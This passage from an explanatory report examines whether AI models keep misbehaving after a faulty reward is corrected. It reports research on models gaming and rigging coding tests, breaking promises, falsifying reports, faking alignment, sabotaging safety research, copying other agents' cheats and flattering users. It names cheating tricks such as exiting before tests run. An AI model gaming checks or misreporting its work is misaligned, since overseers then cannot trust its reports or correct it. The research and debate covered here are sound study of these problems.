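| 0.999 | about 0.001 | about 10,100 |

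The correction is slow because the model rarely recommends B. Suppose the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. In the simplest form of this training, recommending A changes nothing, while recommending B moves θ towards B by an amount proportional to p. At p = 0.999, that move is nearly as large as it can be, but the model recommends B only about once in a thousand times. An adviser can learn that her pay has changed by reading the regulator's letter, without first having to sell a tracker fund.

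Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, studied this problem in programs that had settled on one choice before the rewards suddenly changed. They showed that as a program comes close to always making the same choice, both the average update and the random variation in its updates shrink, so chance is unlikely to move it to a different choice either.

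With more than two options, a correction can also stall halfway. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example in which three options earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The program starts by choosing the worst option 94% of the time, the second-best 5% and the best 1%. Because it tries the second-best option more often than the best, it first learns to favour the second-best, then takes over 7,000 updates to move away from it. By analogy, a model that used to recommend bonds might learn to recommend a fairly good fund and rarely try a tracker that is better. Mei and Osband propose an update that gives little weight to rare choices with below-average rewards, and they prove that it avoids this problem in simple settings. They also found a counterexample in which the method fails when different situations share the same parameters, as they do in a neural network.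 In their test on images of handwritten digits, it still recovered faster than the standard method.

### Whether language models get stuck in this way

The same problem can arise even when a language model doesn't give one answer nearly every time. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's likely answers all earn about the same reward, even if that reward is poor. They point out that this can happen when training tries to reverse an existing behaviour. If a model's likely answers flatter the user in a hundred different ways and the corrected reward scores them all equally badly, training gets almost no signal for changing the behaviour.

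Razin and colleagues thought that near-certainty itself was unlikely to be a problem, because language models usually spread their probability over many outputs. That is less reassuring now that developers train models much more heavily on tasks with checkable answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this training can sharply reduce entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its choices. In one run logged in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and it stopped exploring. If every choice were between two options and the log used the standard units, the probability of the favoured option would have risen from about 95% to about 99%. By the equation above, a correction would then start at less than a third of the speed it would have had before the fall.

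Developers can train the model to imitate examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, so that it doesn't have to find the better answer by itself. In the two-option example, the gradient from an example of B is p rather than p(1 − p), so it is largest when the habit is strongest. Starting from p = 0.999, about 80 updates of the same relative size would make the options equally likely, compared with 10,100 using reward alone. Razin and colleagues found a similar benefit in small language models. On some datasets, reward training that followed imitation training on just 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the score it achieved after imitation training on all of them. Raising the learning rate or rewarding variety did not solve the problem.

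So a bad habit isn't necessarily permanent, but the arithmetic predicts that it will persist if a developer only makes the reward neutral, or corrects it without ensuring that the model tries something better.

### Learning a goal that only matched the reward

A model can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model learns a goal that matched the reward in training and pursues it competently in situations where the two differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, but in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still played well but generally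 ignored the coin and ran to the end, because it had learned to move right.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent could not have learned from the reward whether colour or shape mattered, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

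A developer who corrects a faulty reward can run into the same difficulty. Suppose the new reward favours suitable investments, but in every training case the most suitable investment is also the cheapest. The model may learn to recommend the cheapest investment, which would earn it perfect scores in training but fail a client who needs something else.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Later work has looked for ways to choose informative training levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects levels according to how far the agent falls short of the best possible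 score, which gives the agent more practice on levels where the learned goal and the intended one conflict.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a situation closer to a corrected incentive. Its agents learn to pursue one object, then another. The researchers then present them with two objects and record which one they choose. This kind of experiment can show how much of the first goal remains after training on the second.

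These remedies require the developer to know which goals the training cases fail to separate, and one pair is especially hard to tell apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from labels that are always correct. The agent might learn to predict the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give, and either policy would score perfectly. The two differ only when something fools the engineer. A model could likewise learn to give either good advice or whatever advice its grader (the person or program that scores its answers) will approve.

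### Do models come to pursue reward itself?

If a model learns to aim for the grader's approval, it becomes much more like an adviser on commission. Researchers disagree about how likely models are to learn this.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that this thinking is usually about the task. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has been attending to rubbish, so each press strengthens its tendency to notice and pick up rubbish. Later it may work out that it could press the button itself, but nothing has trained it to care about the button. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer collects rubbish.

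Turner also rejected the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people care more about food, friends and their own children than about the number of their descendants. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as a clean floor.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied in a comment on the essay that if a model understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Training should then favour reward-seeking over time, unless the reward matches the task perfectly. Christiano also thought the comparison with humans was weak evidence, because much more than reward learning shapes what people want.

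Another researcher, Steve Byrnes, defended a softer version of Turner's claim, that a model will not necessarily pursue reward. Early in training, reward and task completion nearly always coincide, so a model may learn to value either or both. If it already values the task and understands its own training, it might avoid situations that would teach it to value reward instead. Lukas Finnveden answered that this is plausible if reward and task completion diverge only in rare cases, such as seizing control of the reward. But if a model can do slightly better on almost every task by working out what its human raters like, it can hardly avoid situations that teach it to value reward.

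The dispute is partly about which systems the argument covers. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, as in the two-option example. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of other learning methods. Turner had also not yet analysed models that learn from text before reward training. This omission matters because a language model has learned about rewards and graders from text before its first reward. Some of its early reasoning may already be about the grader, and training can then strengthen that reasoning.

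Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider it possible that a trained model pursues reward, or that it has separate habits that happen to earn just as much. It might also have a long-term goal of its own and seek high reward only so that training leaves this goal intact. Varied training should favour a general motive such as reward-seeking, since separate habits may not cover an unfamiliar task. But training is rarely thorough enough to select only the highest-scoring policy. Many models never learn certain ways of cheating because they never tried them, so here the p(1 − p) problem helps the developer.

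Rigging a coding test does not show that a model is pursuing reward, because the model might simply have a habit of making tests pass. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from 2026, stresses that these two motives can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards.

### A test that separates reward-seeking from habit

If a reward-seeking model learns that its grader now favours honesty, it should become more honest at once, as a paid adviser would change her recommendations on hearing about new commission rates. A model acting from habit should carry on as before until further training changes its parameters. Researchers can therefore test which kind a model is by changing what it believes about the reward, without rewarding it for anything, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Chen and Gesche ran a similar test on people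 when they ended the bonus and observed the next recommendation.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran such a test at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. The documents described only what each party favours, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The two parties also had to disagree, because a model trained only on what the grader likes might assume that the developer likes it too, and do it for the developer's sake.

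Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in its reward training, before any safety training. In a coding task, each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
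| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version behaved much more like a paid adviser. A second task, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also taught the models about conflicting preferences on harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that the later versions had only become better at learning from documents.

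Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that taught it to tamper with coding tests. The average effect of beliefs about the grader on one point of style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

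These results count heavily against the view that reward training produces only habits, at least in coding tasks. They do not refute Turner's main claim that models will not value reward above all else and for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers a model that seeks approval as a means to some other end. Their evidence of growth during training comes from one training run, and mostly from short tasks.

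The test is also better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling it out. A model may fail to respond because it acts from habit or because it did not recall the documents at the right moment. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please one party, it usually identified that party. But on three of the four sets of tasks, it did not show that the model trained to please users favoured them over the grader.

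A paid adviser stops responding to a commission once she knows that nobody will pay it. Correcting a reward-seeking model is different, because a developer can stop giving rewards without changing what the model expects a grader to reward. The late version of o3 received no reward during these tests, yet in one transcript it reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the code passes its tests, and broke its promise. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that effort moves to whatever is still rewarded. For such a model, that would mean whatever it believes is still rewarded, whether or not anyone is scoring it.

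## Experiments on AI models after a bad reward is corrected

The most direct experiment would be to train a model on a faulty reward until it misbehaves, correct the reward, train it further, and measure its behaviour on the original task and on other tasks. Most studies do only part of this. Some researchers fix the test without retraining the model. Others retrain the model on good examples, or change the original training so that the model learns less from the faulty reward. Their results suggest that corrections usually work on the tasks they cover but often fail on others.

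### Closing loopholes in the test

The simplest correction is to make cheating harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that in 6.5% of cases, AI agents exploited flaws in the tests that graded them. When the researchers put stronger barriers around the grading and let the agents open fewer files, the rate fell to 0.8%, and the agents still completed about 83% of the tasks.

This is a large improvement, but the benchmark compares two environments, not a model before and after retraining. The agents had fewer opportunities to cheat but may have been just as inclined to. Similarly, if a regulator had abolished investment bonds, advisers would have stopped selling them whatever they thought of the bonds.

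Developers also struggle to find every loophole. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a language model's developers removed build logs, leftover patches and other files that could reveal the solution to a coding task. They then set an agent to look for ways to cheat, and it found many that the clean-up had missed. They repeated the process until the agent could find no more. In one task, a model reasoned that a later version of the software probably contained the fix it had to write, and looked up which versions were available.

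Closing loopholes one at a time can shift the cheating to other loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates how societies amend their rules after someone exploits them. In five environments based on historical cases, including one on drug patents, the researchers kept adding rules against the exploits they found while training continued. The model kept finding new loopholes over 100 rounds. Many of the new rules banned the visible form of an exploit, so the model could follow the wording while using the same underlying trick, much as some British advisers renamed their 3% commission an upfront fee. Exploitation continued unless a rule fixed the reward itself.

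Penalties have a similar weakness if they apply only to cheating that a developer can detect. The experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) show a clear case of displacement, in which models that lost reward for detectable cheating ended up cheating at a high rate in ways the detector missed.

Repairing the whole reward avoids this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that an already trained model will change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, once the repair process converges, the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as a trusted reference policy. The proof doesn't address whether a model already trained on the old reward will reach that best policy.

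*IR³* (2026) proposes training such a model further, using either a reward without the part that rewarded cheating or one that also penalises cheating. Adding the penalty discourages cheating more strongly than removing that part alone, but only if the model sometimes answers honestly.

### Misconduct that spread beyond the coding tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They used prompts or invented training documents to tell models about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program before any test had run. They then rewarded the models for passing tests in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, where these tricks could work.

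The AI models learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour of many kinds. Economic models of advice have no equivalent, because in them an adviser misbehaves only where it pays. One explanation is that the AI model has learned from ordinary text that people who cheat also tend to do other bad things, so training it to cheat makes it more like such people in general.

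MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the cheating models ordinary safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, on prompts that resembled everyday chats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misconduct disappeared from tests that looked like chats, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task over several steps. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of agentic tests might still misbehave in 14%.

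Safety training realigned the models in chats, but their misconduct persisted in agentic work. This isn't displacement, because the models already misbehaved in agentic tests before the training, and there is no sign that the misconduct moved there from chats. A developer who looked only at chats would have concluded that the models were fixed.

The natural remedy is to include agentic tasks in the safety training. A later forum post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, lists three measures that worked in Anthropic's study: more diverse safety training, preventing the cheating, and a technique called inoculation prompting.

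*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an earlier Anthropic study by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also found that a correction only partly carried over to other tasks. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, at first in mild ways such as flattering the user. Some models went on to tamper with their own reward. Retraining them not to game the early tasks made the tampering rarer but did not end it.

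Other researchers have found the cheating easier to reproduce than the wider misconduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment on four open models in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2026). When the prompt described the tricks but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most versions of the training.

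Most of the wider misconduct appeared in two tests. In one, a model working as a trading assistant has a chance to frame someone after learning that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. One version of Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, framed someone 27% of the time after learning to cheat, but its average rate of misconduct across all the tests was 6.4%. Misconduct hardly increased in gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that OpenAI had already put through its own training. Reward hacking evidently doesn't always lead to general misconduct, and a model's earlier training may determine how far the misconduct spreads.

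Jose and Stastny, of Redwood Research, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model on 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, and it learned to cheat almost every time. Its misconduct in other settings rose at about the time the cheating began. In control runs, where the same model trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed, misconduct stayed low.

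They also saw training stall, as Razin and colleagues' proof predicts. Once the model cheated in every answer to a problem and every answer earned the same reward, the model stopped changing. A developer who discovered the cheating at that point would have to introduce honest answers from another source.

### Good examples after bad ones

Dubiński and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They first trained it to imitate insecure code, which makes it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful and harmless answers. The fault came from bad examples rather than a bad reward, but the experiment is still relevant because the correction came after the damage.

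After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions. The researchers then asked the same questions but told it to write its answers inside Python code, which resembled the bad training data. With this instruction, 0.41% of its answers were harmful, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers.

Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*, because the bad behaviour returns only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training. They rightly warn that it can give developers false confidence, since a tester who has never seen the training data is unlikely to guess what to include in the prompt to bring the behaviour back.

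But 0.41% is also very low. In the original research on insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the prompt suggested coding. Those figures come from a different experiment, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but the good examples clearly removed most of the problem. Ordinary tests would miss the small amount that persisted.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training worked much less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o again looked safe on the standard questions, but it gave harmful answers 22% of the time when the prompt contained the coding instruction. A model trained this way could pass the usual safety tests and still be dangerous when used as a programming assistant. Good examples may therefore work better when they come after the bad ones than when they are mixed in with them,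 though the two experiments also used different amounts of data.

### Why honest answers can still teach cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* that checking every answer and training a model only on honest ones can fail to prevent cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, coding problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. To pass that test, the model had to add a special case to its code for that input.

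The researchers encouraged cheating with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In it, they told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special cases. The model cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers discarded every answer that cheated, partly by hand, which left 146 honest ones. They then trained the model on these answers without the system prompt.

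The model retrained on honest answers cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. But when the researchers kept the prompt in place during training, the same answers made the model cheat less.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In some, the model wrote that a test was wrong and discussed adding a special case, then solved the problem properly. Training strengthened everything the model had written, including its attention to the tests. The prompt that would have accounted for this attention was absent, so the model learned to think about passing tests by default. A firm might get a similar result if it trained new advisers on transcripts in which colleagues thought at length about their commission and then recommended the right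 fund.

A second possibility is that the honest answers carried traces of the cheating prompt that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. To check this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before this training. But in every model, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it, so the effect does not depend entirely on such traces. They did not train on the code alone, without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

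In GPT-4o-mini, the extra cheating was a new fault rather than an old one that persisted. The results for the GPT-4.1 models suggest that honest examples can still help a model that already cheats often. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. But the experiment shows that training can teach a model something unwanted even when every final answer is rewarded correctly.

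### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is used while the faulty reward is still in place. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour or says that it is acceptable. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write code that worked only on the given tests. If the model then cheats, it is following instructions, so training should be less likely to make it dishonest in general. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model.

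Wichers and colleagues found that this reduced the unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of useful skills. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated nearly 100% of the time during training when the prompt pointed out a loophole, but hardly at all without that instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced the spread of misconduct to other tasks by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's study. It also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose inoculated models still cheated on the coding tests but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit in tests of open models. Misconduct was already rare in most of those tests, which may have left little for inoculation to prevent.

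According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites research by Wong and colleagues, which found that the technique only partly protects against reward hacking itself. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which covers misconduct outside the coding tests, because a model can keep cheating on tests without behaving badly elsewhere.

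The main weakness of inoculation is that the model may still learn the bad behaviour and connect it to the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code behaved well by default, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back.

Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless prompts could bring out the trained behaviour. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character, because the wording was similar.

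The risk seems smaller under the conditions in which developers usually use inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. Repeating the instruction later produced harmful answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, but 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including the model's reasoning also helped in DeepSeek-V3.1. Training on rewards normally uses the model's own answers and often includes its reasoning, which may be why Anthropic had better results. Reward hacking is also a milder fault than impersonating Hitler, and the model may associate it less strongly with other kinds of harm.

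Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same lesson before the faulty training began. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then defended reward hacking in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read the documents. The documents changed what the model said about cheating, but learning to cheat still led to other misconduct, and the documents may have strengthened that effect. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's stated views to predict how it will respond to later training.

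*Recontextualisation* also changes the prompts between writing and training. The developer collects answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model as if it had written them under a prompt that allows misbehaviour. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this teaches the model to behave well even when its instructions permit otherwise. The method reverses the experiment on perfect labels, in which Azarbal and colleagues made a model worse by training it on honest answers written under a bad prompt. Their result supports the idea that answers written under a good prompt should make a model better, but it doesn't measure how well recontextualisation works.

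### How much each repair left behind

The table compares the repairs that have usable figures. The last column shows how much of the original bad behaviour remained. Some of the percentages are calculated from the figures above.

| Repair | Where researchers measured it | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tests, no retraining | Same kind of task | 12% |
| Safety training on chats | Chats | About 0% |
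| Safety training on chats | Agentic tasks | Up to 70% |
| Good examples after bad ones | Questions with a coding instruction | Roughly 1% |
| Inoculation during training | Misconduct in other tasks | 10% to 25% |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the experiments used different models, faults and tests. Cheating on a coding test may also be harder to remove than harmful answers to simple questions, because cheating helps the model complete its task. The same repair, safety training on chats, produced the two results that differ most in the table, so where researchers looked for the fault mattered more than which repair they chose.

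A developer can also go back to a version of the model from before the faulty training and start again, as OpenAI partly did in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Jose and Stastny's control runs suggest that this can work. They started from the same Llama model and trained it only on tasks with the loopholes closed, so it never developed the habit or the misconduct that went with it.

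Restarting from an earlier version of the model is the surest way to remove what the model learned from the faulty reward, but it also discards everything useful learned in the same period. The developer must know when the fault began, and any faults already in the earlier version will remain.

### Faults that researchers can measure

Developers are more likely to fix a fault when they can measure it reliably. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to repair ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing their results.

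The agents could see their scores on three to five tests of each fault but did not know about a further, hidden test. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced almost all of the faults in longer simulated conversations. Agents that tried to improve their score on only one test did not find methods that worked on other tests.

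These improvements are good evidence of realignment, though it is far from complete. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the agents' methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

The methods fit the theory that a model needs examples of the better behaviour, as well as the removal of the reward for the bad behaviour. Of the methods agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so the small models must already have given better answers at least sometimes.

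The agents' methods also did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and improve about 150 methods for each fault, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The experimenters found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, and excluded those attempts.

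In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the model's score to 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Because repairing one fault can make another worse, the researchers rejected any method that significantly increased one of the ten. This check would not detect a repair that worsened a fault they had no test for.

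Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extended reward training on other tasks. This is a serious gap because developers often train a model on coding or other agentic work after teaching it to behave well, and a loophole in those later tasks could bring the fault back.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

A model that rarely cheats alone may start cheating when it sees others cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, mostly on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had a coding problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking an explicit rule against special cases. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

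When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Many agents copied a cheat even after it had failed. In one experiment, another AI agent reviewed the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) also cheated. In a separate experiment, agents were told in an added line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. This reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

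Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat seems to act as permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. A rejected cheat can't give permission, but it still shows how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. The second explanation suggests that leaving a detected cheat where other agents can read it may teach them the method the reviewer wanted to stop.

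This is persistence only in a loose sense, because the faulty test remained after the reviewer punished one cheat, and the agents could see that cheating passed it. Vaid did not repair the test and then check whether the agents kept cheating, so the experiments are better evidence of weak enforcement than of habits that survive a change in incentives. The results resemble the spread of misconduct between colleagues after American advice firms merged.

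The agents carried the behaviour over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above 32%. The behaviour depended mostly on what was in the conversation, and starting a new one removed most of the increase in cheating.

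*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern when single agents played a long series of games. Three leading models often took several games to discover a way to cheat, but once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. The method still worked, so this too may be more a sensible response to a loophole than a habit.

These agents' parameters did not change during the experiments, so a developer could correct them without retraining. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated despite a warning when nobody had labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. When an unlabelled record showed that one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents did the same without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In networks of 256 agents, 12% cheated on the first problem after three rounds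 when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in safety training may partly explain this. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

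Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. Developers may have a stronger reason to delete these cheats if they later train models on the agents' work. A cheat that one agent copied from a shared file would then shape the next model's parameters, and starting a new conversation would no longer remove it.

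## AI advisers in public use: flattery and sponsored recommendations

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong, making this one of the best-documented cases of a faulty reward in a public product.

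### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several weighted signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

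A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer earns the higher total once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The model did well on the company's standard tests. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI trusted the trial. Such trials judge a model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. The trial could show that users liked the answers, but not whether their ratings were a good guide to sound advice. The FCA's surveys of client satisfaction have a similar weakness.

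Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's flattery by withdrawing the model, though it also said it would revise how it used feedback in future. A regulator who changes an adviser's pay leaves the same adviser in place. Withdrawing the model is closer to replacing the adviser with a colleague who never earned the bonus, so it is a case of exit rather than realignment. The equivalent of a pay change would have been to reduce the weight on users' ratings and train the flattering model further. OpenAI's fix therefore provides no evidence on whether a corrected reward would have removed the flattery.

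A model is also easier to replace than a person. OpenAI had kept a copy from before the fault appeared and could give it to every user within about a day. Nobody can bring back an earlier version of a human adviser, and her successor may share her beliefs. Restoring the older model also meant that users lost anything useful in the update, which was meant to improve the model's use of memory and recent information.

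### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Its two accounts contain no sycophancy scores, so they cannot show whether later models improved. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 combined sycophancy and nine other faults in a single score. The more useful measurements come from outside the companies.

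In the broadest of these, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to divide money between investments, and in each one the user said which way they were leaning. Another AI model then counted the arguments in each reply for and against that leaning.

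All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (the share of supporting arguments fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year).

Conlon and Schwardmann also measured how much the models agreed with users and how much they flattered them, and found no significant trend in either. Sycophancy therefore seems to have persisted. There is no sign that companies removed the compliments but left their models just as inclined to take the user's side, which would have lowered flattery but not the other measures. GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2, averaged together, were more sycophantic than 73.5% of the other models. The rollback probably removed an unusual excess of flattery and left the ordinary amount.

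A steady average can hide changes in one company's models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48, which is not significantly different from the first score. The rise was small overall and came mainly from certain test categories and model versions.

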